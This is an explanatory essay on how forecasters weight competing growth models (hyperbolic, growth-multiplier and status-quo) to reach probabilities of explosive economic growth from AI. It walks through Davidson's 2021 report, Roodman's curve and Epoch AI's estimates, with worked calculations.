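# How subjective model weights change published probabilities of explosive economic growth

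## What is explosive growth, and what does it mean to weight a growth model?

Explosive growth would mean the world economy growing about ten times as fast as it does now. Growth is usually measured by gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, which equals population multiplied by average income. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% growth in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, at which the economy would double every two to three years. Output would grow almost fourteenfold in a decade at that rate, compared with about a third at 3% (own calculation). Davidson illustrates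 the difference with electrification, which took from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

Tom Davidson studied explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker wanted to know how soon artificial intelligence might transform society, and whether ordinary economic forecasting gave good reason to dismiss the idea. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, examined the same questions in 2023. Davidson and Epoch AI each published a probability of explosive growth this century, and each had to decide how much to trust growth models that disagree with one another.

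### Three kinds of growth model

Hyperbolic models extrapolate the very long run. Estimates of GWP go back to 10,000 BCE, and on those estimates growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to this acceleration in 2020. Without its random component, and at modern levels of output, the curve reduces to

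growth rate of GWP = s × Y^B

where Y is GWP and s and B are constants estimated from the data. Roodman's B is about 0.55, so every doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling then takes roughly two thirds as long as the one before, and an endless series of doublings fits into about three times the length of the first (own calculation). That is why the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full report behind the summary, does not take the infinity literally: any growth model holds only within a limited range, and this one would fail at physical limits if not before. But the curve passes 30% on the way up, and most fits put that within decades. The ancient data are very uncertain, though, and most papers on long-run growth describe a single step up around the industrial revolution, not a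 smooth acceleration.

In semi-endogenous growth models, technology improves because people work on improving it. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. This fits the past 80 years fairly well, since the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person grew only at a constant rate. The models also imply a slowdown, because the United Nations projects much slower population growth this century, and growth in the number of researchers would probably slow too. If AI can do the research, however, the same models imply that economic growth would speed up.

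Status-quo forecasts are based on growth since 1900. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year, and most of the papers Davidson examined assume that technology will keep improving at a constant rate. The models he describes project growth in world income per person of 1–2% a year to 2100. He groups these with a range of other views, from a marked slowdown to a rise to 4%. Some estimates of AI's effect also fit in this group. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts the results of a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu into an AI contribution of 0.12% a year, and compares it with the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30% or more by the end of the decade.

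The gap between those two scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) comes as much from the choice of growth model as from any disagreement about the technology.

### Why a workforce that output can buy makes growth accelerate

An input to production is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms reinvest part of what they earn. For most of history labour was too: more output meant more food, which meant more people, who produced more ideas. This feedback ended around 1880 in the richer countries, where people began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Davidson argues that AI able to replace human workers would restore it, since output can buy more AI.

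In his summary, he uses laptops as an example. An extra billion laptops, given to the people who need them most, would raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would add very little, because nobody would be free to use them. AI that could do the work people do on laptops would remove that shortage of people.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the Epoch AI paper, put the argument into two equations. Once AI can do the work of human labour, output is

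Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, now including the computers that run the AI workers. The exponent β measures how output responds to capital. If β is 1, doubling the capital doubles the output, as it should if one can simply copy every factory and everything inside it. Scarce land or energy would push β below 1. Technology, meanwhile, improves according to

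(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is investment in research, λ is the strength of the response to that investment, and φ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/φ is the long-run return to research: if research investment grows by 10% a year for long enough, technology ends up growing by 10% times λ/φ. Growth accelerates when

λ/φ + β > 1

To see why, suppose that output grew at a steady rate g, with fixed shares of it going to research and to new capital. Capital would eventually grow at g too, and technology at (λ/φ) × g, so output would have to grow at (λ/φ + β) × g. If λ/φ + β is greater than 1, output would grow faster than g, so no steady rate can last and the growth rate keeps rising. If it is exactly 1, exponential growth can continue. If it is less than 1, the feedback is too weak to sustain exponential growth. Economists call the case above 1 increasing returns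 to accumulable inputs. It arises because ideas do not run out with use, so any number of factories can share one design.

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the US economy, so β need only exceed 0.68 for the two to sum to more than 1. Elsewhere they give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital, so the sum for today's economy is only 0.62. If machines replace workers and β equals 1, the sum is 1.32 (own calculation). Their appendix also shows that, above the threshold of 1, the growth rate rises at least in proportion to a positive power of Y, which is the form of Roodman's curve. Once labour can be accumulated, the research-based model and the long-run trend therefore both imply accelerating growth, and a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence is probably counting some of it twice.

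A narrower version of the loop relies on software alone. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, which research raises. When computing power is held constant, capital does not grow along with efficiency, so λ/φ alone must exceed 1 in Erdil and Besiroglu's notation. This condition is harder to meet, although the paper describes its model as something of a lower bound because it leaves out gains in the AI's intelligence.

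None of this sets a date for explosive growth. Growth can accelerate and still not reach 30% by 2100, or it can run into a bottleneck, something that stays scarce and holds the economy back even when AI does most of the work. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy raises the more general worry that the further one takes a model from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to cause errors. This is a reason not to trust a model fully, even when its algebra is correct.

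### Weights and averages

A model weight puts a number on that trust. It is the share of belief, between 0 and 1, that a forecaster gives to one model, and the weights on all the models must add up to 1. Each model also has a component probability, the chance of explosive growth if that model is right. The overall probability is the weighted average

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on model i and pᵢ is its component probability.

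Take two models and some invented numbers. A hyperbolic model gives explosive growth a probability of 0.80, a status-quo model gives it 0.02, and the forecaster puts weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on them. The result is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215, or about 22%. Now move 0.10 of weight from the status-quo model to the hyperbolic one. The answer rises to 0.293, a gain of 7.8 percentage points. The general rule for moving an amount Δw from model 2 to model 1 is

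ΔP = Δw × (p₁ − p₂)

so the effect depends on the gap between the component probabilities as well as on the size of the move. Had the two models given 0.30 and 0.25, the same shift would have added half a percentage point. Two forecasters can argue at length about which of two theories is better and find that it hardly matters to the forecast, because the theories agree on this one outcome.

The component probabilities need as much care as the weights. A model that assumes constant technological progress gives explosive growth a probability at or near zero only because the assumption rules out a break in the trend. Davidson thinks such models are suitable for projecting growth if this century resembles the last, but poorly suited to judging how likely a break is. A forecaster who agrees should either raise the component probability above the model's own estimate or reserve some weight for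 the possibility that none of the models is right. This caution reflects what Davidson calls the "ignorance story", that growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another acceleration.

### Headline and conditional probabilities

Some published figures answer the question "how likely is explosive growth?" and others answer "how likely is it if we build sufficiently advanced AI?" The answer to the first is a headline probability and the answer to the second a conditional one. They are linked by

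P(explosive) = P(AI) × P(explosive given AI) + P(no AI) × P(explosive without AI)

This is the same averaging formula, with the arrival of AI in place of a model. If explosive growth without AI is very unlikely, the second term is small and the headline figure is close to the product in the first term. Davidson uses this approximation in his summary, multiplying a probability above 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a probability above one third that explosive growth follows, to get at least 10%.

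Confusing conditional and unconditional probabilities can create a disagreement or hide one. In the debate with Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI gives explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and puts the chance of AI that matches human capacities this century at about 80%. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional probability of 52%, leaving aside explosive growth without AI (own calculation). Clancy's conditional figure is 10% to 20%. He gives no probability for the arrival of such AI, but with Besiroglu's 80% his range would become 8% to 16%. Someone who compared Clancy's 10% to 20% with Davidson's unconditional "at least 10%" might think they agreed, but Davidson's conditional figure is above one third.

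Specialists also confuse conditional and unconditional probabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but in the appendix where he derives it, 30% is the unconditional probability and the conditional one is about 60%. Their own "about even" odds refer to automation and explosive growth together in the introduction, but to explosive growth given the AI in the discussion.

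### Definitions in use

The threshold also varies. The main text of Davidson's report defines explosive growth as annual GWP growth above 30% by 2100. Its Appendix G, the source of the 30% probability, defines it as growth in GWP per person above 30%, in a period that lasts more than ten years and begins before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu require GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest previous level. Clancy and Besiroglu require at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade, which Clancy interprets as 20% annual growth per person.

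It makes little difference whether growth is measured in total output or output per person. If population grows by 0.5% a year, 30% growth per person means 30.7% growth in total (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison with the previous peak matters only after a disaster. If GWP fell from 100 to 70 and rebounded to 94.5 the next year, it would have grown by 35%, but their definition would exclude this recovery because output would still be below its previous peak.

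Duration matters much more. Erdil and Besiroglu call their definition consistent with earlier ones, but a single year can satisfy it, while the test in Appendix G requires more than ten years of growth above 30%, which multiplies income per person at least 13.8 times. If automation raised output tenfold in six years and growth then returned to normal, that would meet Epoch AI's definition but fail the Appendix G test (own calculation). The case is not far-fetched, since Erdil and Besiroglu examine a one-off surge of this kind as a route to explosive growth. Barring an earlier collapse or a shrinking population, any future that passes the Appendix G test also meets Epoch AI's definition, so a consistent forecaster should give Epoch AI's version at least as high a probability.

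Clancy's 20% threshold has the opposite effect, because 20% growth is easier to reach than 30%. He places most of his probability near the low end of the explosive range, so his figure would presumably be lower with a 30% threshold.

The table lists the main published figures with the condition attached to each. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most or all of the tasks in the economy.

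| Source | Probability of explosive growth | Conditional? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main report | Above 10% | No | GWP growth above 30% |
| Davidson, Appendix G | About 30% | No | Growth per person above 30% for over ten years |
| Davidson, Appendix G | About 60% | Yes, on AI robots this century | Growth per person above 30% for over ten years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, introduction | About even | No | GWP 30% above its previous maximum |
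| Erdil and Besiroglu, discussion | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Yes, on AGI this century | GWP 30% above its previous maximum |
| Besiroglu, in Clancy and Besiroglu | 65% | Yes, on AI doing the vast majority of human tasks | Ten times the past century's rate for a decade |
| Clancy, in Clancy and Besiroglu | 10–20% | Yes, on the same AI | Ten times the past century's rate for a decade |

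## What does each growth model predict, and what does averaging them give?

The hyperbolic curve gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability close to 1, while forecasts that extend the record since 1900 give it a probability close to 0. A variant of the curve that starts from today's global growth rate gives a probability slightly above one half. Because these probabilities are so far apart, their average depends heavily on the weights. Each probability also depends on choices about data and method, some of which work much like weights.

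### A curve through 12,000 years

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, set out to find a base rate. Someone reasoning from the details of today's economy would expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will run out of catching up to do. Roodman asked instead how the growth rate has changed in the past as the world economy got larger. His equation is

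dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

where Y is GWP, dY is its change over a tiny interval of time dt, and dW is a random shock that arrives afresh in every interval. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks, and δ allows for slow decay, which he estimates at almost nothing. Dividing the sY^(1+B) term by Y recovers the earlier formula, s × Y^B, and his preferred B of 0.55 has a standard error of 0.05.

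Because of the shocks, one starting point can lead to many histories. A plague or a bad climate might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and the delay would compound, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the same work, Roodman (2020) explains that he hoped randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, however, the fitted model puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10^69. It gives a median year of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The simulations account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, so these figures overstate how confident a forecaster should be. The forecaster has to allow for that possibility separately,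 through the model weight.

The model's median date for 30% growth is only slightly before its median date for infinity, because the curve without its shocks takes only about seven years to go from one to the other (own calculation). Davidson reports a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth in this model, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. (The opening of his Appendix F has 2044 and a range of 2033 to 2063, a difference small enough to come from rerunning the simulation.) A version of Roodman's paper posted in May 2026 is still dated June 2020 and uses data that stop in 2019, so it is not a new test of the model.

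The preferred fit uses just 35 observations. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 prices, and gets a GWP of $1.6 billion. His income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who has world estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates. Between those years, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. Most of the series therefore consists of population estimates multiplied by a nearly flat income estimate. The assumption can also make income move in the wrong direction. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in this series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Roodman allows for the uncertainty by giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of the modern ones.

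He also fitted the model to different versions of the data. I calculated the last column below by substituting his estimates and 2019 GWP into s × Y^B.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one point per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 7.1% |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.4% |
| From 1 million BCE, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 8.5% |
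| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.9% |

Roodman prefers one point per decade because annual figures include business cycles, in which a good year tends to precede a worse one, and this lowers the estimate of B. This is reasonable, but the choice moves the median by 26 years in the data starting in 10,000 BCE. Errors in the ancient figures matter far less. Scaling every observation down in proportion to its uncertainty moved the median from 2047 to 2050, and scaling them all up moved it to 2043.

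Changing what the model describes has larger effects. The model gives a median date of 2175 (standard error 48 years) when fitted to world population alone, because population growth has slowed so much since the 1960s. It gives 2065 (standard error 43 years) when fitted to income per person in France, which stands in for the richest economies. But the model fits income per person poorly, and when run forward from 10,000 BCE, these fits put the median date of infinite income before 6000 BCE. The statistical method also affects the results. Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population, the closest forerunner of this work, used a simpler technique and estimated B at 1.03, nearly twice Roodman's estimate for the same variable.

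Accelerating growth can also end in collapse. In one of Roodman's simulations with several inputs, the economy uses up natural resources faster than they recover. Output accelerates until the resources run out, then falls to zero. Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, since people would probably change course. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the past two centuries, not as a forecast of any particular date.

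### Where the curve goes wrong

The preferred fit implies growth of 7.1% in 2019, but in Roodman's own data GWP grew by 2.9% that year. Davidson attributes the error to the model treating the slow growth of recent decades as a run of bad luck, after which growth should return to the long-run curve. Without further shocks, growth on the curve would reach about 10% by 2026 (own calculation), while the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1%.

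Davidson reports that GWP in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what the model predicted from earlier data, which he calls surprising but not hugely so. These misses look mild largely because the model's shocks are so big. With Roodman's estimates, a typical shock at today's level of output moves annual growth by about 10 percentage points in either direction, whereas growth in his data stayed between about −1% and 7% in every year from 1951 to 2019 (own calculations). Under a model that allows for swings that large, growth in any decade will seldom be a serious surprise. Roodman warns that the random term may misjudge how random economic history is, because he chose its form to keep the equation solvable.

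The model misses the Industrial Revolution more clearly. When Roodman fitted it to data only up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time adding the data up to the previous date, and output was above the 90th percentile both times. Since 1990, output has been persistently low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, and high ones would not tend to follow each other. The runs of high and low results suggest that growth has had distinct phases lasting a century or so, which a single smooth curve cannot reproduce.

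Davidson considers whether the present phase is just another pause in the acceleration of growth. Growth has failed to accelerate before, for example between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and later sped up again. But the economy grew only 1.7-fold during that pause, and it has grown 5.4-fold since 1970. In the richest countries, growth has been roughly steady for about 120 years, while output rose ten- to fifteenfold. The current pause is the longest on record when measured by how much the economy has expanded without growth speeding up. Davidson takes this as weak evidence of a systematic cause, and thinks the most likely one is the fall in birth rates that broke the link between output and population. If so, the curve fit earlier growth but stopped applying in about 1880.

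### Doubts about the ancient data

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed Davidson's report in draft, questions whether the curve fits the past. Davidson describes Garfinkel's view as a "slow step-change": growth was low and roughly constant for thousands of years, rose once between about 1500 and 1900, and then levelled off. Garfinkel studied whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution in more depth than Davidson did, and reached a different conclusion. The disagreement is hard to settle because the population figures come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

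Davidson accepts that growth may have been about constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, and that this would undermine the evidence for the accelerating mechanism. But he argues that it would hardly change the prediction, because growth was certainly much lower in ancient times than it is now, and any model of this type will predict more acceleration when fitted to low early growth and high recent growth. He refitted Roodman's model to shorter and shorter stretches of data. The model still gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability above 50% if the data start in 1300 or earlier, but not if they start in 1600 or later.

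That reply supports the predicted date but not the model. Bad data change the prediction little because the model can get from low growth to high growth only by accelerating continuously. It would predict much the same date even if Garfinkel were right and the acceleration were a single step. So the stability of the prediction is no reason to give the model more weight, and doubts about the data are a reason to give it less.

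Kremer tested whether more people produce more ideas by comparing five regions that had no contact for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If they do, regions that began with more people should have ended up with better technology. By 1500 the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120 (own calculation), though with only five cases other explanations, such as the size of the territory, are hard to exclude. The model's failure to predict the Industrial Revolution is evidence against it and in favour of a step. Davidson concludes that the feedback from people to ideas probably played an important part in growth but does not fully explain it.

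### Starting from today's growth rate

Davidson built his "growth multiplier" model to correct two faults in Roodman's curve. The curve treats growth in neighbouring periods as unrelated, apart from the effect of the economy's size, and recent history as no more relevant than ancient history.

1. Divide the past into periods in which GWP grew by a fixed factor, r, which he sets at 1.6.
2. Find the average growth rate in each period and divide it by the rate in the period before. If growth went from 2% to 3%, the growth multiplier is 1.5.
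3. Draw one of these multipliers at random, with recent ones more likely to come up, and apply it to the current growth rate.
4. Let the economy grow at the new rate until GWP has risen by another factor of 1.6, then draw again.

At 3% growth, a period lasts about 16 years. If the draw is 1.5, growth rises to 4.5% and the next period lasts 11 years. If it is 0.8, growth falls to 2.4% and the next period lasts 20 years (own calculation). Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible dates. Growth has risen by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled, so an average run would take about seven doublings, or 75 years, to get from 3% to 30% (own calculation).

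The 40% is close to the 46% per doubling in Roodman's curve, so the two models accelerate at almost the same pace. Most of the difference between them comes from where they start. Roodman's curve starts from 7.1% growth in 2019, which is plainly wrong, since actual growth was 2.9%. Without its shocks, the curve reaches 30% growth in the late 2030s. Starting it from 2.9% would delay that to the mid-2070s (own calculation). Davidson thinks his own model overcorrects, because one slow period holds down growth in every later period, and he would expect some return to the long-run trend. He did not build a version between the two.

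With his preferred settings, the model gives explosive growth a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, with a 15% chance that it never happens. He says he does not take the precise numbers seriously. The probability by 2100 must be slightly above 50%, and 52% is a reasonable estimate (own calculation).

The preference for recent multipliers is also a judgement. Davidson expresses it as a discount. With a discount of 0.9, an observation's weight falls by a tenth for each halving of the economy's size going back in time. He reports how much different discounts delay the median date compared with no discount.

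| Discount | Weight of an 1820 observation (2000 = 100%) | Delay in years, r = 1.6 | Delay in years, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 38% | 21 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 46 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 12% | 89 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 190 | 34 |

The last two rows may be mislabeled. Their weights fit discounts of about 0.7 and 0.6, so the delays of 89 and 190 years may belong to those discounts (own calculation).

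Without a discount, the median is 2082. A discount of 0.9 keeps it within this century, 0.85 moves it to about 2103, and 0.8 to about 2128 (own calculation). Davidson favours 0.9 or 0.95 and considers 0.8 or lower unreasonable, because such values let the last 50 years of data dominate a forecast that extends much further ahead. His argument is sensible, but no statistical test supports it. Someone who believes that the economy changed fundamentally around 1900 would want a steep discount, and would then find explosive growth by 2100 less likely than not. The choice of r, which Davidson calls fairly arbitrary, also matters when the discount is steep. In the bottom row, the delay is 34 or 190 years depending on r.

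The discount is in effect a model weight applied to individual observations, so combining it with model weights risks counting the same doubt twice. A forecaster who thinks modern growth is the better guide can discount the old data heavily or give more weight to a forecast that leaves it out, but needs a separate reason for each to do both.

### Forecasts from growth since 1900

Davidson found three methods that economists use to project growth to 2100. The simplest is statistical. It treats growth in income per person in year t as

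gₜ = μ + uₜ

where μ is a constant long-run rate and uₜ is a fluctuation that averages out to zero. Growth can stay above or below μ for decades, but it has no way of rising for good. Explosive growth would require μ to have been enormous all along, with bad luck hiding it for a century. Another method adds up capital, workers and technology, and excludes a break in the trend by holding technological progress at a constant rate, usually its average since 1900.

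That assumption is convenient but has little theoretical support. Roodman shows that if every input in a standard growth model, including technology, responds to output, steady growth essentially never occurs. Output tends to accelerate or decay, so a modeller who wants a constant growth rate has to assume it. Davidson suggests that a statistical model with an extra parameter for acceleration, fitted to data since 1900, would probably give explosive growth a low probability, but not nearly as low as existing models do. His report does not include such an estimate.

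Asking experts avoids the problem, since they can allow for a break that their models exclude. Davidson relies on a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, who asked peer-nominated experts to forecast the average annual growth of world income per person up to 2100, giving a median and several other percentiles. The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points, and no expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. Davidson calls this the status-quo side's most compelling evidence against explosive growth.

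Davidson also lists reasons for caution. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. They were shown growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration or about AI, and they were not asked about outcomes to which they gave less than a 10% chance. An expert could therefore have given explosive growth a 9% chance without the results showing it, although he doubts that many did.

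Another difficulty is that the survey asked about average growth over the whole century. If growth per person runs at 2% from 2020 to 2090 and at 30% for the next ten years, the average over the 80 years is only 5.1%, below the 6% limit. The fitted distribution gives an average that high a probability of about 0.3% (own calculations), which makes it unlikely but far from impossible. Davidson remarks that explosive growth lies more than 25 standard deviations from the mean of the statistical forecasts, but this compares a single explosive period with an average over the century. The status-quo component probability is low on any reading, but how low depends on the shape of the far tail, which the survey did not cover.

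Semi-endogenous models predict even slower growth if AI does not take over research, because when the number of researchers grows half as fast, income per person eventually does too. Davidson assigns about a 75% probability to these models being the explanation for steady growth since 1900, and about 20% to some other mechanism that keeps growth steady until 2100. In both cases, growth stays far below 30% a year as long as human workers remain essential.

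### Averaging the three

The following example is an own calculation and not a forecast by either author. It gives the hyperbolic curve a component probability of 1, the growth multiplier model 0.52 and the status-quo forecast 0. The weighted average then reduces to

P = w₁ + 0.52 × w₂

where w₁ is the weight on the hyperbolic curve and w₂ the weight on the multiplier model.

| Weight on hyperbolic curve | Weight on multiplier model | Weight on status quo | Probability by 2100 |
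|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10% |

An informed person might choose any of the three sets of weights, yet the results differ by a factor of five. The status-quo forecast adds nothing to the total, so the result depends largely on the weight given to the accelerating models. If those two models together get a weight of 0.4, the result is between 21% and 40%, however the forecaster divides the weight between them. A forecaster who reports 26% on this basis is mostly reporting 40% confidence that the long-run acceleration will continue. The formula makes the forecast consistent with that belief but provides no evidence for the belief itself.

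Equal weighting also involves a judgment, because the result depends on how one counts the models. The hyperbolic curve and the multiplier model use the same data and almost the same rate of acceleration, so they are closer to two versions of one model than to two independent models. If the accelerating family and the status quo get half the weight each, and the two accelerating models split their half equally, the probability falls from 51% to 38%. If the three status-quo methods count separately, so that each of the five models gets a fifth of the weight, it falls to 30%.

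The component probabilities matter less, except for the status-quo probability when the status quo gets most of the weight. If a steeper discount on old data cut the multiplier model's probability from 0.52 to 0.40, the middle row would fall from 26% to 22%. If the status-quo probability were instead raised to 0.05, to allow for breaks that its models leave out, the top row would rise by less than 2 percentage points, but the bottom row would rise from 10% to 14%.

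The right weights also depend on the horizon. If he considered only the two historical trends, Davidson would rely more on the record since 1900 for the near future, because those data are recent and better. For more distant dates, he would rely increasingly on the long-run acceleration. Weights suited to 2040 would then understate the probability of explosive growth by 2100.

### Weight on none of the models

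The average so far assumes that one of the three models is right. Davidson's "ignorance story" also gives some weight to the possibility that growth will follow neither the accelerating trend nor the status quo.

Davidson thinks that people who see growth as a series of step-changes should reach the same conclusion. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described history this way, with the steps from hunting to farming and from farming to industry each bringing faster growth. From the timing of past steps, he tentatively predicted another by 2100, after which the economy would double every two weeks or less. Davidson thinks there are far too few cases to establish a pattern. But he also thinks that someone who accepts the earlier steps needs a reason to believe there will be no more, and that failing to imagine the next one is not a good reason, since people in 1600 could not have imagined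 industrial production.

Davidson calls the ignorance story reasonable and says he puts "some weight" on it, but he gives no number for that weight or for the probability of explosive growth if the story is true. Moving 0.2 of the weight in the middle row from the status quo to ignorance would raise the result from 26% to 28% if that probability were 0.1, and to 36% if it were 0.5 (own calculation).

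He puts more weight on the explanation that growth accelerated while more output led to more people, and became steady when it no longer did. If AI becomes a close substitute for human workers, he is inclined to trust projections somewhere between Roodman's curve and his own multiplier model, although he regards no model as reliable in that case. If it does not, he would use the status-quo forecasts. The weight on the accelerating trend therefore depends mostly on whether and when someone expects such AI to arrive. For example, he thinks someone who expects it to take three decades to affect growth should move the multiplier model's median from the 2080s to about 2110.

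## How did Open Philanthropy's 2021 report arrive at about 30%?

Davidson thinks the choice between growth models depends on whether AI comes to replace human workers, so his calculation begins with that question. Appendix G of his report lays it out as a tree, with a probability at each fork. Four of these probabilities determine the chance of explosive growth:

- AI capable of driving explosive growth arrives by 2080: 45%
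- AI of this kind has a strong tendency to cause explosive growth: 80%
- An unanticipated bottleneck prevents it anyway: 25%
- Explosive growth happens without such AI: 2%

Multiplying along the branches and adding the results gives

P = 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.27 + 0.011 ≈ 28%

which he rounds to 30%. He describes the process as a pragmatic guide that involves vague concepts and difficult judgement calls, and he warns that others may not find it useful. Its advantage is that a reader who disagrees with one judgement can replace it and keep the rest.

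### An AI worker by 2080

To keep the questions concrete, Davidson imagines AI robots that can each replace one human worker at a lower cost. In a growth model, such robots are a perfect substitute for labour in both production and research. He then asks how advanced AI would have to be, at a minimum, to have a similar effect. He concludes from the models he examined that it would have to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and the introduction of new technologies. His "extremely rough-and-ready" answer is a virtual worker, an AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely.

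A virtual worker cannot do physical work such as laying bricks. Davidson believes it would probably help people develop the necessary robotics quickly, but he leaves his reasons out of the report. The tree has no branch for this step, so the calculation treats it as certain. Some of the doubt is included in his estimate of when the AI will arrive, which is fairly cautious partly because human-level robotics may be necessary too.

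The 2080 deadline allows time for growth to build up. Even machines that can do everything people can would have to be produced in large numbers before they added much to the human workforce. If AI workers started at 1% of that workforce and doubled in number every two years, they would take about 13 years to match it (own calculation). In the models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30%. He has not investigated the delay in depth, but he expects it to be years, not decades, and so considers 2080 conservative. If he is right, a virtual worker that arrived in 2085 could still cause explosive growth before 2100, but that case would fall on the tree's branch without the AI, where explosive growth has a 2% chance.

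The 45% is a weighted average of three estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and growth theory plays almost no part in it.

### Would AI workers accelerate growth?

Davidson next asks whether the virtual worker, if it arrives in time, would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth, leaving aside unforeseen obstacles. The answer depends on what makes income per person grow. In idea-based models, growth ultimately comes from research aimed at new technology, while in accumulation models it comes from the build-up of machines or human skills.

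Davidson put AI robots into many idea-based models and found that growth accelerates at realistic parameter values, even though ideas get harder to find. Based on the evidence about research productivity that Erdil and Besiroglu also use, land and other fixed resources would need an exponent of about 0.32 or more to stop the acceleration (own calculation), but Davidson's example uses 0.1.

Accumulation models disagree with one another. Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, as Davidson presents it, starts from

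Y = AK^α × (BL)^(1−α), with B = K/L

where L is labour and B is the productivity of each worker, which rises in exact proportion to the capital per worker. Substituting for B cancels out L and leaves Y = AK. Extra workers, human or artificial, then add nothing to output, so AI robots would not speed up growth. In Kenneth Arrow's model of the same year, firms learn as they accumulate capital, so that B = K^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. Labour stays in the equation, and if machines can do its work, output becomes

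Y = AK^(1 + γ(1−α))

The exponent is greater than 1, so doubling the capital more than doubles output, and growth accelerates.

Frankel's model implies that extra workers would add nothing to output, which Davidson calls seemingly absurd. He thinks the accumulation models that predict no explosive growth have serious problems. But he does not fully trust the ones that do predict it either, because capital accumulation has no strong intuitive link with AI and the prediction could be an accident of the equations.

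He arrives at 80% in three steps:

1. He puts about 80% of the weight on idea-based models, which predict explosive growth.
2. He raises this to 90%, because some accumulation models also predict it, as do some models that leave technological progress unexplained.
3. He cuts it back to 80%, because the models may fail once machines can replace workers entirely.

The 80% in the first step is a model weight, and the 80% in the last step is the probability of an outcome. They are equal only because the two adjustments cancel.

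Davidson's steps also imply numbers he does not state. If idea-based models have a component probability of 1, reaching 90% means giving the other models a component probability of one half, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Cutting 90% to 80% then requires an 11% chance that all the models fail, assuming that AI would have no tendency to cause explosive growth in that case. If the tendency had a 50% chance of existing when the models fail, the same cut would require a 25% chance of failure (own calculations). The 50% assumption is closer to Davidson's ignorance story, in which not understanding growth is a reason to keep explosive growth open as a possibility. His cut therefore implies either considerable doubt about the models or too low a probability of that tendency if they fail.

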